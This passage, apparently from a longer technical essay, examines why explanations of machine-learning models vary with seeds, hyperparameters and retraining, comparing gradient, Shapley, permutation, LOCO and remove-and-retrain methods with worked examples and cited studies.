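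A weakness of the experiment is that it always used the same seed for the sources of randomness it held fixed, so all the networks in the data-order and dropout pools for a dataset started from the same weights. On Waveform, these pools averaged 83.2%, more than a point below the pools with varying weights. With 100 networks per pool, the gap is unlikely to be due to chance, so this seed probably gave a poor starting point. Repeating the experiment from several starting points would show whether the effect of data order and dropout masks depends on the starting weights.

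### A baseline for overlap

Overlap between two explanations is hard to judge without a baseline, because some features may be important for nearly every input. Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2021), in *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions*, provide one. For each tabular dataset, they trained 500 networks with different seeds and compared samples of 24. They also trained networks with the same seed but with one training example left out. As a baseline, they compared a single network's gradients for different inputs. The last three columns give the average overlap in the top five features.

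| Dataset | Inputs on which any of 24 seeds disagree | Same input, different seeds | Same input, one example removed | Different inputs, same network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 57.0% | 27% | 49% | 20% |
| Adult | 8.7% | 83% | 89% | 46% |
| Seizure | 6.0% | 12% | 25% | 14% |
| Warfarin | 9.8% | 67% | 92% | 37% |
| Taiwanese Credit | 8.2% | 76% | 91% | 55% |

Networks that make consistent predictions can still have inconsistent explanations. The Seizure networks differed on fewer predictions than the Adult networks, but their explanations had far less in common. Two Seizure networks' explanations for the same input shared slightly fewer top features than a single network's explanations for two different inputs.

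Fixing the seed lets someone reproduce a model exactly, but the explanation may still change as soon as new data arrive. In the fourth column, removing one of German Credit's only 800 examples changed about half of the top five features, even with the same seed.

Black and colleagues also proved that two classifiers can predict the same labels and have almost arbitrarily different gradients. The second classifier can start from any bounded, continuous and piecewise differentiable function g. Adding a large constant to g wherever the first classifier predicts +1, and subtracting it wherever the first classifier predicts −1, produces a function whose sign gives the same labels as the first classifier. Its gradient is still that of g except near the boundaries. The theorem guarantees only that the labels match, and the two classifiers' scores can be very different.

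Retraining changes the explanations of tree ensembles as well. In *Rashomon in the Streets*, Spieker, Betten and colleagues (2025) trained models on traffic scenes to identify which object had caused a car's action. All 100 boosted-tree models performed within 2% of one another, and 32 of the 116 graph neural networks were within 5% of the best. The paper reports significant disagreement between explanations within both groups and suggests that the ambiguity is inherent in the problem. That is plausible if the features are highly correlated, which they probably are, because they describe the same objects over five successive frames. But the tree models also trained on random subsets of the features, which would lead different models to divide credit among the features differently.

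### Random noise and disagreement between methods

Two explanations can also differ because they come from different methods, or because a method relies on random sampling. In *An Empirical Evaluation of the Rashomon Effect in Explainable Machine Learning*, Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2023) separated these causes by changing one thing at a time. They trained up to 100 networks per dataset that differed only in their starting weights. The networks had very similar outputs. On Breast Cancer, a dataset with 30 features, the average distance between two networks' predicted probabilities was 0.0019 on a scale from 0 to 1.

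To measure the noise in KernelSHAP's explanations, they ran it ten times on the same network and input. KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values by fitting a linear regression to the network's outputs on randomly masked inputs. With 25 masked inputs, the default in the software they used, the average distance between two repeats on the Breast Cancer dataset was about 83,000. With 50 it was 0.45, and with 125 it was 0.21. The first figure is probably so large because 25 data points can't determine 30 regression coefficients. Someone using the default could easily mistake this noise for an effect of retraining.

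Müller and colleagues therefore used 300 masked inputs when they compared networks. Plain gradients involve no random sampling, so if two networks have different gradients for the same input, the networks must compute different functions. The explanations still varied a lot between networks by most measures. Gradient methods on tabular data were an exception when measured by Euclidean distance, but this may not mean that the explanations agreed. The researchers explained probabilities, whose gradients are close to zero when a network is confident, so two gradients can be close together and still rank the features differently.

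Two explanation methods can disagree about the same fixed network and both be right. Suppose a model computes min(5·x1, 1) + 0.5·x2. At (1,1), the gradient is (0, 0.5), because a small change in x1 has no effect. Integrated gradients with a zero baseline gives (1, 0.5), because raising x1 from 0 to 1 adds 1 to the output. The methods rank the features in opposite orders because they measure different things. This model is additive, so disagreement with a gradient map isn't evidence of an interaction, whereas disagreement between partial dependence, SHAP and permutation importance is.

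Müller and colleagues tested whether the same pairs of explanation methods disagree most on every network, as they would if disagreement depended only on the methods. They ranked the ten possible pairs of five methods by how much each pair disagreed on each network, then correlated the rankings from different networks. The average correlation was between 0.57 and 0.73 when they measured disagreement by the top features, and between 0.69 and 0.95 when they used Euclidean distances.

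These averages are probably too high because they leave out correlations that weren't statistically significant. With ten items, that excludes everything between about −0.51 and 0.51. Retraining can also change which methods agree, so two methods that agree on one network may not agree on the next.

### Hyperparameters as causes

Karimi, Muandet and colleagues (2022), in *On the Relationship Between Explanation and Prediction*, kept the seed fixed and studied the effects of hyperparameters. For each of four image datasets, they used an existing collection of 30,000 small convolutional networks. Its creators had drawn hyperparameters such as the optimiser, learning rate and dropout rate independently at random. Because of this, comparing the networks that used a certain optimiser with those that didn't, and averaging over the other settings, estimates that optimiser's effect, much as a randomised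 trial estimates the effect of a medicine.

They estimated each effect twice for the same image, once on the predicted probabilities and once on the explanation. To compare two outputs a and b, they used

k(a, a) − 2·k(a, b) + k(b, b)

where k measures similarity. With their main choice of k, the result is 0 for identical outputs and approaches 2 for very different ones. They then correlated the effects on predictions with the effects on explanations. A dummy method that returns the prediction as its own explanation has a correlation of 1, but the four real methods reached only about 0.5 at most.

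Next, they tried to separate the influence hyperparameters have on explanations through the prediction from the influence they have by other routes. They shuffled the predictions among the networks, recomputed the explanations for the shuffled predictions and repeated the analysis. They concluded that the gap between real methods and the dummy method grows in more accurate networks, and that hyperparameters influence explanations too much by routes other than the prediction.

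The dummy method is a poor ideal, however. Changing the starting weights doesn't affect the prediction at (1,1), where both models trained on the two-bit data output 1. But it changes the Shapley values from 0.8 and 0.2 to 0.2 and 0.8, as it should, because the two functions differ at other inputs. If networks reach similar predictions in different ways, we would expect faithful explanations to produce a low correlation.

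Karimi and colleagues also write that most of the influence on explanations from SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image) and GradCAM comes from the hyperparameters, not the trained model. But these methods use only the trained network, the image and the class, so a hyperparameter can affect the explanation only by changing the network. Any effect that bypasses the prediction comes through the rest of the network's behaviour, which an explanation is supposed to describe.

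Comparing accuracy levels is also difficult because predictions vary less among accurate networks, which tends to lower any correlation with predictions. Even the most accurate 1% of the CIFAR-10 networks were only 50% to 57% accurate. Nevertheless, the study shows that a hyperparameter's effect on predictions is a poor guide to its effect on explanations, so a developer who changes the optimiser and sees the same predictions still has to recheck the explanations.

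### Ensembles that abstain

An ensemble combines the outputs of several models, so it should depend less on any one seed. Black and colleagues' selective ensembles take a vote among networks trained with different seeds and abstain if the result could easily be due to chance. For two classes, their two-sided binomial test at the 5% level requires the following majorities.

| Networks | Votes needed | Abstentions, German Credit | Abstentions, Adult |
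|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Impossible | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 9 | 29.1% | 4.3% |
| 15 | 12 | 20.5% | 3.2% |
| 20 | 15 | 16.5% | 2.4% |

An ensemble of five networks always abstains because even a unanimous vote would occur 6.25% of the time (2 × 0.5⁵) if each vote were a coin flip. With ten or more networks, no two ensembles gave different predictions for the same test input. If abstentions count as errors, accuracy with 20 networks was 66.4% on German Credit, compared with 74.7% for an ordinary vote. The drop was much smaller on Adult, from 84.2% to 83.0%.

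Averaging the gradients of the networks in each ensemble also made the explanations more consistent, roughly doubling agreement on the main measures. We would expect this from any average. On German Credit, gradients from two single networks had a correlation of 0.28. If each network varies independently around a common average, the correlation between two averages of 15 networks should be about 0.85, even though the individual networks differ as much as before.

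The averaged gradient doesn't quite explain the decision either, because it describes the average score, while the ensemble decides by vote. Small changes to an input usually leave every vote the same, so the gradient of the vote count is zero almost everywhere. Averaging the networks' scores before deciding would avoid this mismatch, but the ensemble would still take more computation to train and run than a single network.

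### What an average hides

Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2021), in *Partial Order in Chaos*, show how an average can suggest more certainty than the models justify. They trained five networks on data from the function

−8·cos(x1 − x2)·cos(x1 + x2) + 1.5·x3

plus a little noise, with a fourth feature that had no effect. The product looks like an interaction, but it equals −4·cos(2·x1) − 4·cos(2·x2), so the function is additive and treats x1 and x2 alike. They explained the predictions at a point where the two features had the same value, so neither should have been more important.

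The average of the five networks had a lower error than any single network. Its Shapley values were 4.65 for x2, 3.90 for x1, 2.23 for x3 and −0.15 for the irrelevant feature. Averaging the features' ranks across the networks also put x2 above x1. In the network with the second-lowest error, x1 ranked above x2, but neither average shows this. The averaged explanation describes the averaged model faithfully but is still misleading about the function that generated the data.

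As a partial remedy, Apicella and colleagues recommend reporting how much an averaged attribution varies between models, or how often each feature is among the most important. This would expose cases where a feature counts strongly for a prediction in one network and strongly against it in another, so the average is close to zero. Laberge and colleagues argue that users can't tell from the variance which comparisons to trust. In their example, the variance was highest for x1 and x2, yet every network ranked both above the other two features.

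They propose keeping only the comparisons on which all good models agree. The result is a partial order, in which some pairs of features have no ranking. Here x1 and x2 both rank above x3, which ranks above the fourth feature, but neither x1 nor x2 ranks above the other. They prove that every comparison in the partial order also holds in the averaged rankings, so the method only removes claims from those rankings.

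A larger tolerance ε can leave fewer claims, because it lets more models into the Rashomon set and a single model that contradicts a comparison is enough to remove it. For additive models, kernel ridge regression and random forests, Laberge and colleagues can check for agreement without training every good model separately. For neural networks, people usually have to rely on a sample of trained models, and another seed might produce a model that contradicts a comparison on which the sample agreed.

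A partial order can also leave out something true and useful about the model an organisation uses. For the two models trained on the two-bit data, the partial order at (1,1) doesn't rank the features. Suppose a bank uses only the first model. Switching off x1 lowers an applicant's score from 1 to 0.03, while switching off x2 lowers it to 0.63. The applicant needs to know that x1 matters more, even though another seed would have reversed the ranking.

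## Explaining a fitted model and explaining the procedure that produced it

A bank that uses one trained model may see no reason to care what training with another random seed would have produced. The general argument is that an explanation of a model is about its fitted function, which the model's weights determine. Anyone who has the weights therefore seems to gain nothing by learning how training produced them.

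The argument is sound for someone with a complete description of the function. It is weaker for someone who has seen only a few outputs, and it fails when people use an explanation to make claims about the data or about a model they have not yet trained.

### Are the premises true?

Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt something close to the first premise in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They define mechanistic interpretability, the study of networks' internal computations, as the search for explanations that are about the model itself, describe its causal mechanism and could turn out to be false. Such explanations cover more than the function a network computes, since different circuits can compute AND in different ways. But the weights determine a network's mechanism as well as its function, so the argument still holds if we replace "function" with "model".

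People who want an explanation are not always asking about the model. *What Does Explainable AI Explain?* (Freiesleben, 2022) describes four people who might use a model that predicts strokes. A doctor who disagrees with a prediction wants to know which features it depended on, and an insurer wants to know whether customers could game the model. Both need an explanation of the model. A scientist looking for unknown risk factors wants to learn about strokes. A patient who wants advice needs to know about both the model and strokes, because a change that lowers the predicted risk doesn't necessarily lower the actual risk.

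The second premise is nearly true. The full function from a hospital record to a predicted risk also includes the preprocessing, such as the rule that replaced missing lung measurements with 332 in the intensive-care data. The size of an interaction depends on a distribution of the inputs, which the weights don't contain. But a developer can supply the preprocessing and the distribution without describing how training produced the weights.

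The inference is weak because nobody can read a billion weights and see what the outputs are, even though the weights determine every output. For the two-bit model with weights (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), we can calculate all four outputs, and learning that gradient descent started from zero doesn't change any of them. With a large network, or a model behind a web service, people know only the outputs they have looked at.

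### Explaining a model from a few queries

Suppose an auditor can submit inputs to a model with 25 yes-or-no features and see the exact score for each. If she knows nothing else, she has to try all 33,554,432 inputs, because the last one could be an exception. If she knows that the developer trained boosted trees of depth 2, she can rule out interactions of order 3 and above, so she needs only the inputs with at most two features switched on. Applied to those scores, the masking formula gives her all the main effects and pair interactions, which determine every other output.

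| What the auditor knows | Queries needed |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 33,554,432 |
| Trees of depth 5 | 68,406 |
| Trees of depth 2 | 326 |
| Trees of depth 1 | 26 |

Depth is a hard limit, so the auditor can rely on it as long as the developer's account is true, but most effects of training are only tendencies. Suppose she has seen a two-bit model output 0 at (0,0) and 1 at (1,1), and knows that the training data contained only these inputs. She can then expect 1/3 at (1,0) if the model was trained by plain gradient descent from zero, and 1 if it was trained with input dropout without rescaling. If she is wrong about the data or the starting weights, her prediction may also be wrong. Querying the model at (1,0) would give her the output without any knowledge of how it was trained.

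Knowing the training procedure therefore partly substitutes for querying the model. This knowledge is most useful to outsiders, such as an applicant who has received one decision. Developers know the procedure best, but they can also query the model without limit. Outsiders usually have to rely on someone else's account of how the model was trained.

### Partial dependence and importance for a learner

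A scientist studying heart disease can query her model as often as she likes, but another sample of patients would have produced a different model. *Relating the Partial Dependence Plot and Permutation Feature Importance* (Molnar, Freiesleben and colleagues, 2023) therefore distinguishes explanations of one fitted model from explanations of the learner, the algorithm that turns data into models.

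For one model f, the partial dependence on a feature at the value x is

PD(x) = average over examples i of f(x, the other features of example i)

and the permutation importance of the feature is

PFI = average loss with the feature's values shuffled − average loss

To explain the learner, Molnar and colleagues refit the model m times on different parts of the data. For each fit, they compute partial dependence (PD) or permutation feature importance (PFI) on the examples left out of training, then average the results.

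They also estimate how uncertain the average is. If the m results have sample variance s², the usual estimate of the variance of their mean is s²/m. That is too small here, because the training sets overlap. If each refit uses a random 63.2% of the examples, any two training sets share on average 63.2% of their rows. Molnar and colleagues borrow a correction that Claude Nadeau and Yoshua Bengio devised for estimates of model performance:

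variance of the mean = (1/m + n_test/n_train) · s²

Suppose five refits give a feature importances of 0.03, 0.05, 0.07, 0.09 and 0.11. The mean is 0.07 and s² is 0.001. Without the correction, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.031 to 0.109, so the feature seems to matter. With the correction, using n_test/n_train = 0.368/0.632 = 0.58, the interval runs from −0.008 to 0.148, which includes zero. More refits would shrink the uncorrected interval towards zero width, even though they add no new patients.

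To test the correction, Molnar and colleagues simulated data with y = x1 − x2 plus noise and counted how often 95% intervals contained the learner's true average. The next table gives the percentages for 15 refits on bootstrap samples (drawn with replacement) of 1,000 examples.

| Learner | PD, uncorrected | PD, corrected | PFI, uncorrected | PFI, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 41 | 89 | 25 | 68 |
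| Random forest | 38 | 87 | 42 | 90 |
| Decision tree | 57 | 96 | 42 | 90 |

The ordinary formula worked as intended when every refit used fresh data, so the overlap caused the problem. The correction helps a lot but is still too optimistic for linear models. It assumes that the correlation between two refits depends only on how many examples they share, which Molnar and colleagues say is usually wrong. *Imputation Uncertainty in Interpretable Machine Learning Methods* (2025) reaches much the same conclusion. Molnar and colleagues recommend about 15 refits, because coverage got worse as they added more.

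### What refitting leaves out

They applied the method to records of 918 patients. A single random forest ranked cholesterol and the resting electrocardiogram among the most important features, but the average over 15 refits put sex and an exercise measurement in their place. Only two features, the slope of one segment of the electrocardiogram and the type of chest pain, had intervals that excluded zero. The single forest's curve for age had a bump around 50, which the average smoothed out. The bump is weak evidence about heart disease, but it is still part of that forest, so a doctor explaining the forest's score for a 50-year-old should take it into account.

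These intervals describe how results vary between refits, but not the learner's inductive bias, which every refit shares. *Analyzing Error Sources in Global Feature Effect Estimation* (2026) splits the error of a partial dependence curve into systematic bias and variation between fits. Molnar and colleagues prove that if a learner returns the true function on average, its partial dependence is also right on average. The same guarantee for permutation importance also requires squared error and a version of shuffling that respects the correlations between features. Real learners often don't return the true function on average, and some, like the lasso, are biased by design.

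A partial dependence curve can be correct and still not show an interaction. Another of the simulations included the term x3·x4, with all features spread evenly between 0 and 1. A linear model can't represent this product, but its partial dependence on x3 is on average a line with slope 1/2, the same as the true function's, because x4 averages 1/2. In the true function, the slope for any one example equals x4, so it can be anywhere from 0 to 1, and refitting the linear model a thousand times wouldn't reveal this variation.

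In *xplainfi*, which describes their software package of the same name, Burk, Ewald and colleagues (2026) add the data-generating process as a third target of explanation, after the model and the learner. Since nobody has the true function, they suggest approximating it with the strongest learner available, for example by searching over many kinds of model. They admit that in practice this is very similar to explaining a learner. All nine packages they compared could explain a fitted model, but only two fully supported refitting. Someone who uses a standard tool to learn about the data will therefore usually get an answer about one fitted model.

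### Removing a feature and training again

Another way to measure importance is to train a second model without the feature and see how much the error rises. Statisticians call this leave-one-covariate-out, or LOCO:

LOCO = average loss of the model trained without the feature − average loss of the full model

The example from the additive-model section, with two copies of one feature and target y = x1, shows how different this is from shuffling. Suppose the feature has variance 1. *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) proves that, for a linear model fit by least squares, a feature's expected permutation importance is twice its squared weight times its variance.

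| Model | Shuffle x1 | Shuffle x2 | Retrain without x1 | Retrain without x2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy boosting, x1 chosen | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Greedy boosting, x2 chosen | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Average of the two rows above | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Ridge, tiny penalty | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

LOCO is zero everywhere because the retrained model uses the other copy. Zero is the right answer for a hospital deciding whether it can stop paying for one of two sensors, provided it retrains the model. But if the sensor for x1 starts giving random readings and the hospital keeps the first greedy model, the error rises by 2, as permutation importance predicts.

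The third row is what a learner-level importance would give if the software broke ties at random. It describes neither greedy model nor an ensemble that averages their predictions, which has weights of 1/2 and importances of 0.5.

LOCO also doesn't show that the two copies matter together. Removing both raises the error from 0 to 1, so reports based on LOCO should include scores for groups of correlated features, which Burk and colleagues' package supports.

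When features are imperfectly correlated, permutation importance and LOCO differ by degree. Burk and colleagues simulated y = 2·x1 + x3 plus a little noise, where x1 has a correlation of 0.8 with an irrelevant feature x2. If each feature has variance 1, the theoretical permutation importances of x1 and x3 are 8 and 2. LOCO counts only the part of x1 that x2 can't predict, so the theoretical LOCO values are 4 × (1 − 0.8²) = 1.44 for x1 and 1 for x3.

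| Method | x1 | x3 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffling, theory | 8 | 2 | 4 |
| Shuffling, random forest | 6.67 | 1.82 | 3.7 |
| LOCO, theory | 1.44 | 1 | 1.4 |
| LOCO, random forest | 0.75 | 0.50 | 1.5 |

(The ratios are safer to compare than the scores. The LOCO scores lie below their own confidence intervals, presumably because the two use different summaries of the errors.)

*Disentangled Feature Importance* (2025) shows that, under squared error, redrawing a feature from its distribution given the other features measures the same quantity as LOCO, up to a factor of two, without retraining the model. According to the paper, both methods are suitable for selecting features, but not for measuring how much signal a feature carries when it shares that signal with others.

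*Decorrelated Variable Importance* (2021) instead proposes estimating what LOCO would have been if the features had been independent. This widens the confidence intervals, which become infinitely wide when features are exact copies. *Feature Importance* (2023) argues that this is the correct answer, because the data then can't determine a feature's importance. For questions about the world, that seems better than confidently reporting zero importance.

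### Shuffling tests how a model extrapolates

Hooker and Mentch object to shuffling because it creates inputs unlike any in the training data. If a model uses both sex and pregnancy, for instance, shuffling tests it on pregnant men. In one simulation, five of ten features had a coefficient of 1, and two of these five had a correlation of 0.9. When the model was a random forest or a neural network, shuffling ranked the correlated pair above the other three, and often above a feature with a coefficient of 1.2. It ranked the features correctly for linear models.

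A smaller example shows why. The target was x1 plus noise, and x2 was irrelevant but had a correlation of 0.9 with x1. Where there were data, the forest's output depended almost entirely on x1. In the empty corners, where one feature was high and the other low, it depended on both, because each tree's prediction there came from whichever group of examples its splits happened to reach. Shuffling x2 moves many examples into those corners, so x2 appears to matter.

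*Mathematical Theory of Collinearity Effects on Machine Learning Variable Importance Measures* (2025) notes that tree-based methods can also understate the importance of correlated features when the coefficients and correlations have opposite signs.

The results that Hooker and Mentch call misleading are misleading about the data but accurate about the forest, which does respond to x2 in those corners. The forest's behaviour there comes almost entirely from the learning algorithm, since there were no data to constrain it. An insurer worried about people gaming the model would want to know about this behaviour, while a scientist looking for risk factors would not.

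### Testing explanations by retraining

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, used retraining to test explanations rather than to produce them. Their method, remove-and-retrain, takes the pixels that an explanation ranks highest, replaces them with the average colour in both the training and test images, and trains new networks from scratch. If accuracy falls sharply, the pixels were probably informative.

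They retrained because a fixed network handles altered images badly. Removing a random 90% of the pixels from ImageNet photographs cut an existing ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.68% to 0.5%. New networks trained on such images reached 63.53%, so most of the drop came from the images' unfamiliar appearance rather than from lost information.

In this test, plain gradients, integrated gradients and a third basic method were no better than a random ranking. Two methods that combine gradients from several noisy copies of an image did much better.

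But a poor score doesn't prove that an explanation is unfaithful. The first greedy model uses only x1, so a faithful explanation ranks x1 first. If we remove x1 and retrain, the new model uses x2 and is just as accurate, so the faithful explanation appears worthless. Hooker and colleagues recognise that redundancy can have this effect and recommend removing increasing shares of the features, since accuracy should drop once all the copies are gone. That reveals the redundancy but doesn't show which copy the original model used. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that the benchmark also favours blurry explanations.

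### True to the model or true to the data

Chen and colleagues describe a choice between explanations that are true to the model, which their loan applicants needed, and explanations that are true to the data, which suited the search for leukaemia genes.

The leukaemia experiment also shows that changing how a model is trained can achieve some of what changing the explanation method would. When Chen and colleagues replaced the lasso with an elastic net, which shares weight among correlated genes, Shapley values that break the correlations identified more of the true genes than they had with the lasso. They judge this about as effective as applying the conditional version of Shapley values to the lasso. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, while preparing the conditional values took six hours on a laptop.

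This is a counterexample to the irrelevance argument when the explanation is used as evidence about the world. Both gene rankings are faithful to their own models, but a biologist should trust the elastic net's ranking more as a list of candidates because of how that model was trained. Neither approach can identify which of two highly correlated genes drives the response, so the biologist still needs an experiment.

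Chen and colleagues mention that conditional Shapley values can also alert people to possible bias. If a developer leaves a sensitive feature such as race out of a model, these values can still give it credit when other features act as proxies for it. However, this credit doesn't mean that changing only a person's recorded race would change the score.

The two versions agree when features are independent, so Chen and colleagues suggested rewriting models in terms of independent underlying factors. *Disentangled Feature Importance* similarly measures how much signal from independent hidden factors reaches the prediction through each observed feature. Using such factors removes the need to choose between the two versions only if people can understand the factors.

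### The case for studying training

Naomi Saphra, who studies how language models develop during training, thinks researchers pay too much attention to finished models. In her 2023 essay in The Gradient, *Interpretability Creationism*, she used the title phrase for methods that look only at a network's final state. In Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves* (2025), she said that most research is about how a model works, while she wants to know why it works that way.

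One of Saphra's examples concerns neurons in image classifiers that respond strongly to a single class, such as cats. Networks perform better if researchers prevent these neurons from developing during training, even though the neurons look essential. She suggests that some structures are vestigial, like the human tailbone.

The example has the same ambiguity as the two copies. Training a network without cat neurons is like LOCO and shows that networks of this kind don't need them. Switching the neurons off in a finished network is like shuffling a feature and tests whether that particular network depends on them. A network can depend heavily on a structure even if a retrained network would do better without it.

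Saphra answers that switching off a neuron is a crude test. The neuron may interact strongly with the rest of the network, so the resulting damage doesn't reveal what the neuron was doing. Switching it off may also put the network into a state that never occurs in normal use, which is close to Hooker and Mentch's objection to shuffling.

Training also offers evidence, because a structure that is responsible for an ability should appear at about the same time as the ability. Saphra describes a masked language model (one trained to fill in missing words) that developed a certain internal structure and then quickly improved at difficult grammar. Timing alone is weak evidence, because many things change together during training. The evidence is stronger if the structure and the ability go together across many runs that differ only in their random seeds, since coincidence is then less likely.

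In her own work, text classifiers trained with different seeds fell into distinct clusters that generalised differently. Analysing the final weights alone could not rule out that one cluster contained only slower runs that would eventually have joined the other. By examining checkpoints, she and her co-authors found that models near the centre of a cluster became more firmly part of it as training continued, although some others did move to the better cluster.

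This kind of research is often called developmental interpretability. It looks for the stages in which a network's internal structure forms, as Nanda and colleagues did when they followed the change from memorising to adding on a circle. The main obstacle with large models is access. Saphra says that companies rarely release intermediate checkpoints, and that researchers even more rarely get to compare several training runs of a large model.

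### When a training story replaces a check

The main risk is that people will accept a plausible story about training instead of checking the model. A developer might argue that a network has only weak interactions because dropout suppresses them. With the two-bit data, plain gradient descent produced an interaction of 1/3, and dropout without rescaling produced one of −1. Dropout does tend to suppress interactions, but it didn't in this model, as four queries would have shown.

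Saphra compares untested explanations of finished networks to just-so stories. Untested accounts of training can be just-so stories too, and she accepts much of this in the 2023 essay. She writes that causal claims require interventions, that claims based on training dynamics may need experimental confirmation, and that some simple claims don't require looking at training at all. She proposes repeating any analysis of the final model at several earlier checkpoints, which adds to the existing checks.

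The unused circles in the modular addition network show how the two kinds of evidence can complement each other. Zhong and colleagues identified the circles by testing the finished network, then offered a conjecture about training to explain why they existed. If the conjecture is right and the weak circles formed early to help with nearly opposite pairs, removing them at an early checkpoint should hurt performance on those pairs more than removing them at the end. If it doesn't, the conjecture is probably wrong, but the finding about the final network still holds.
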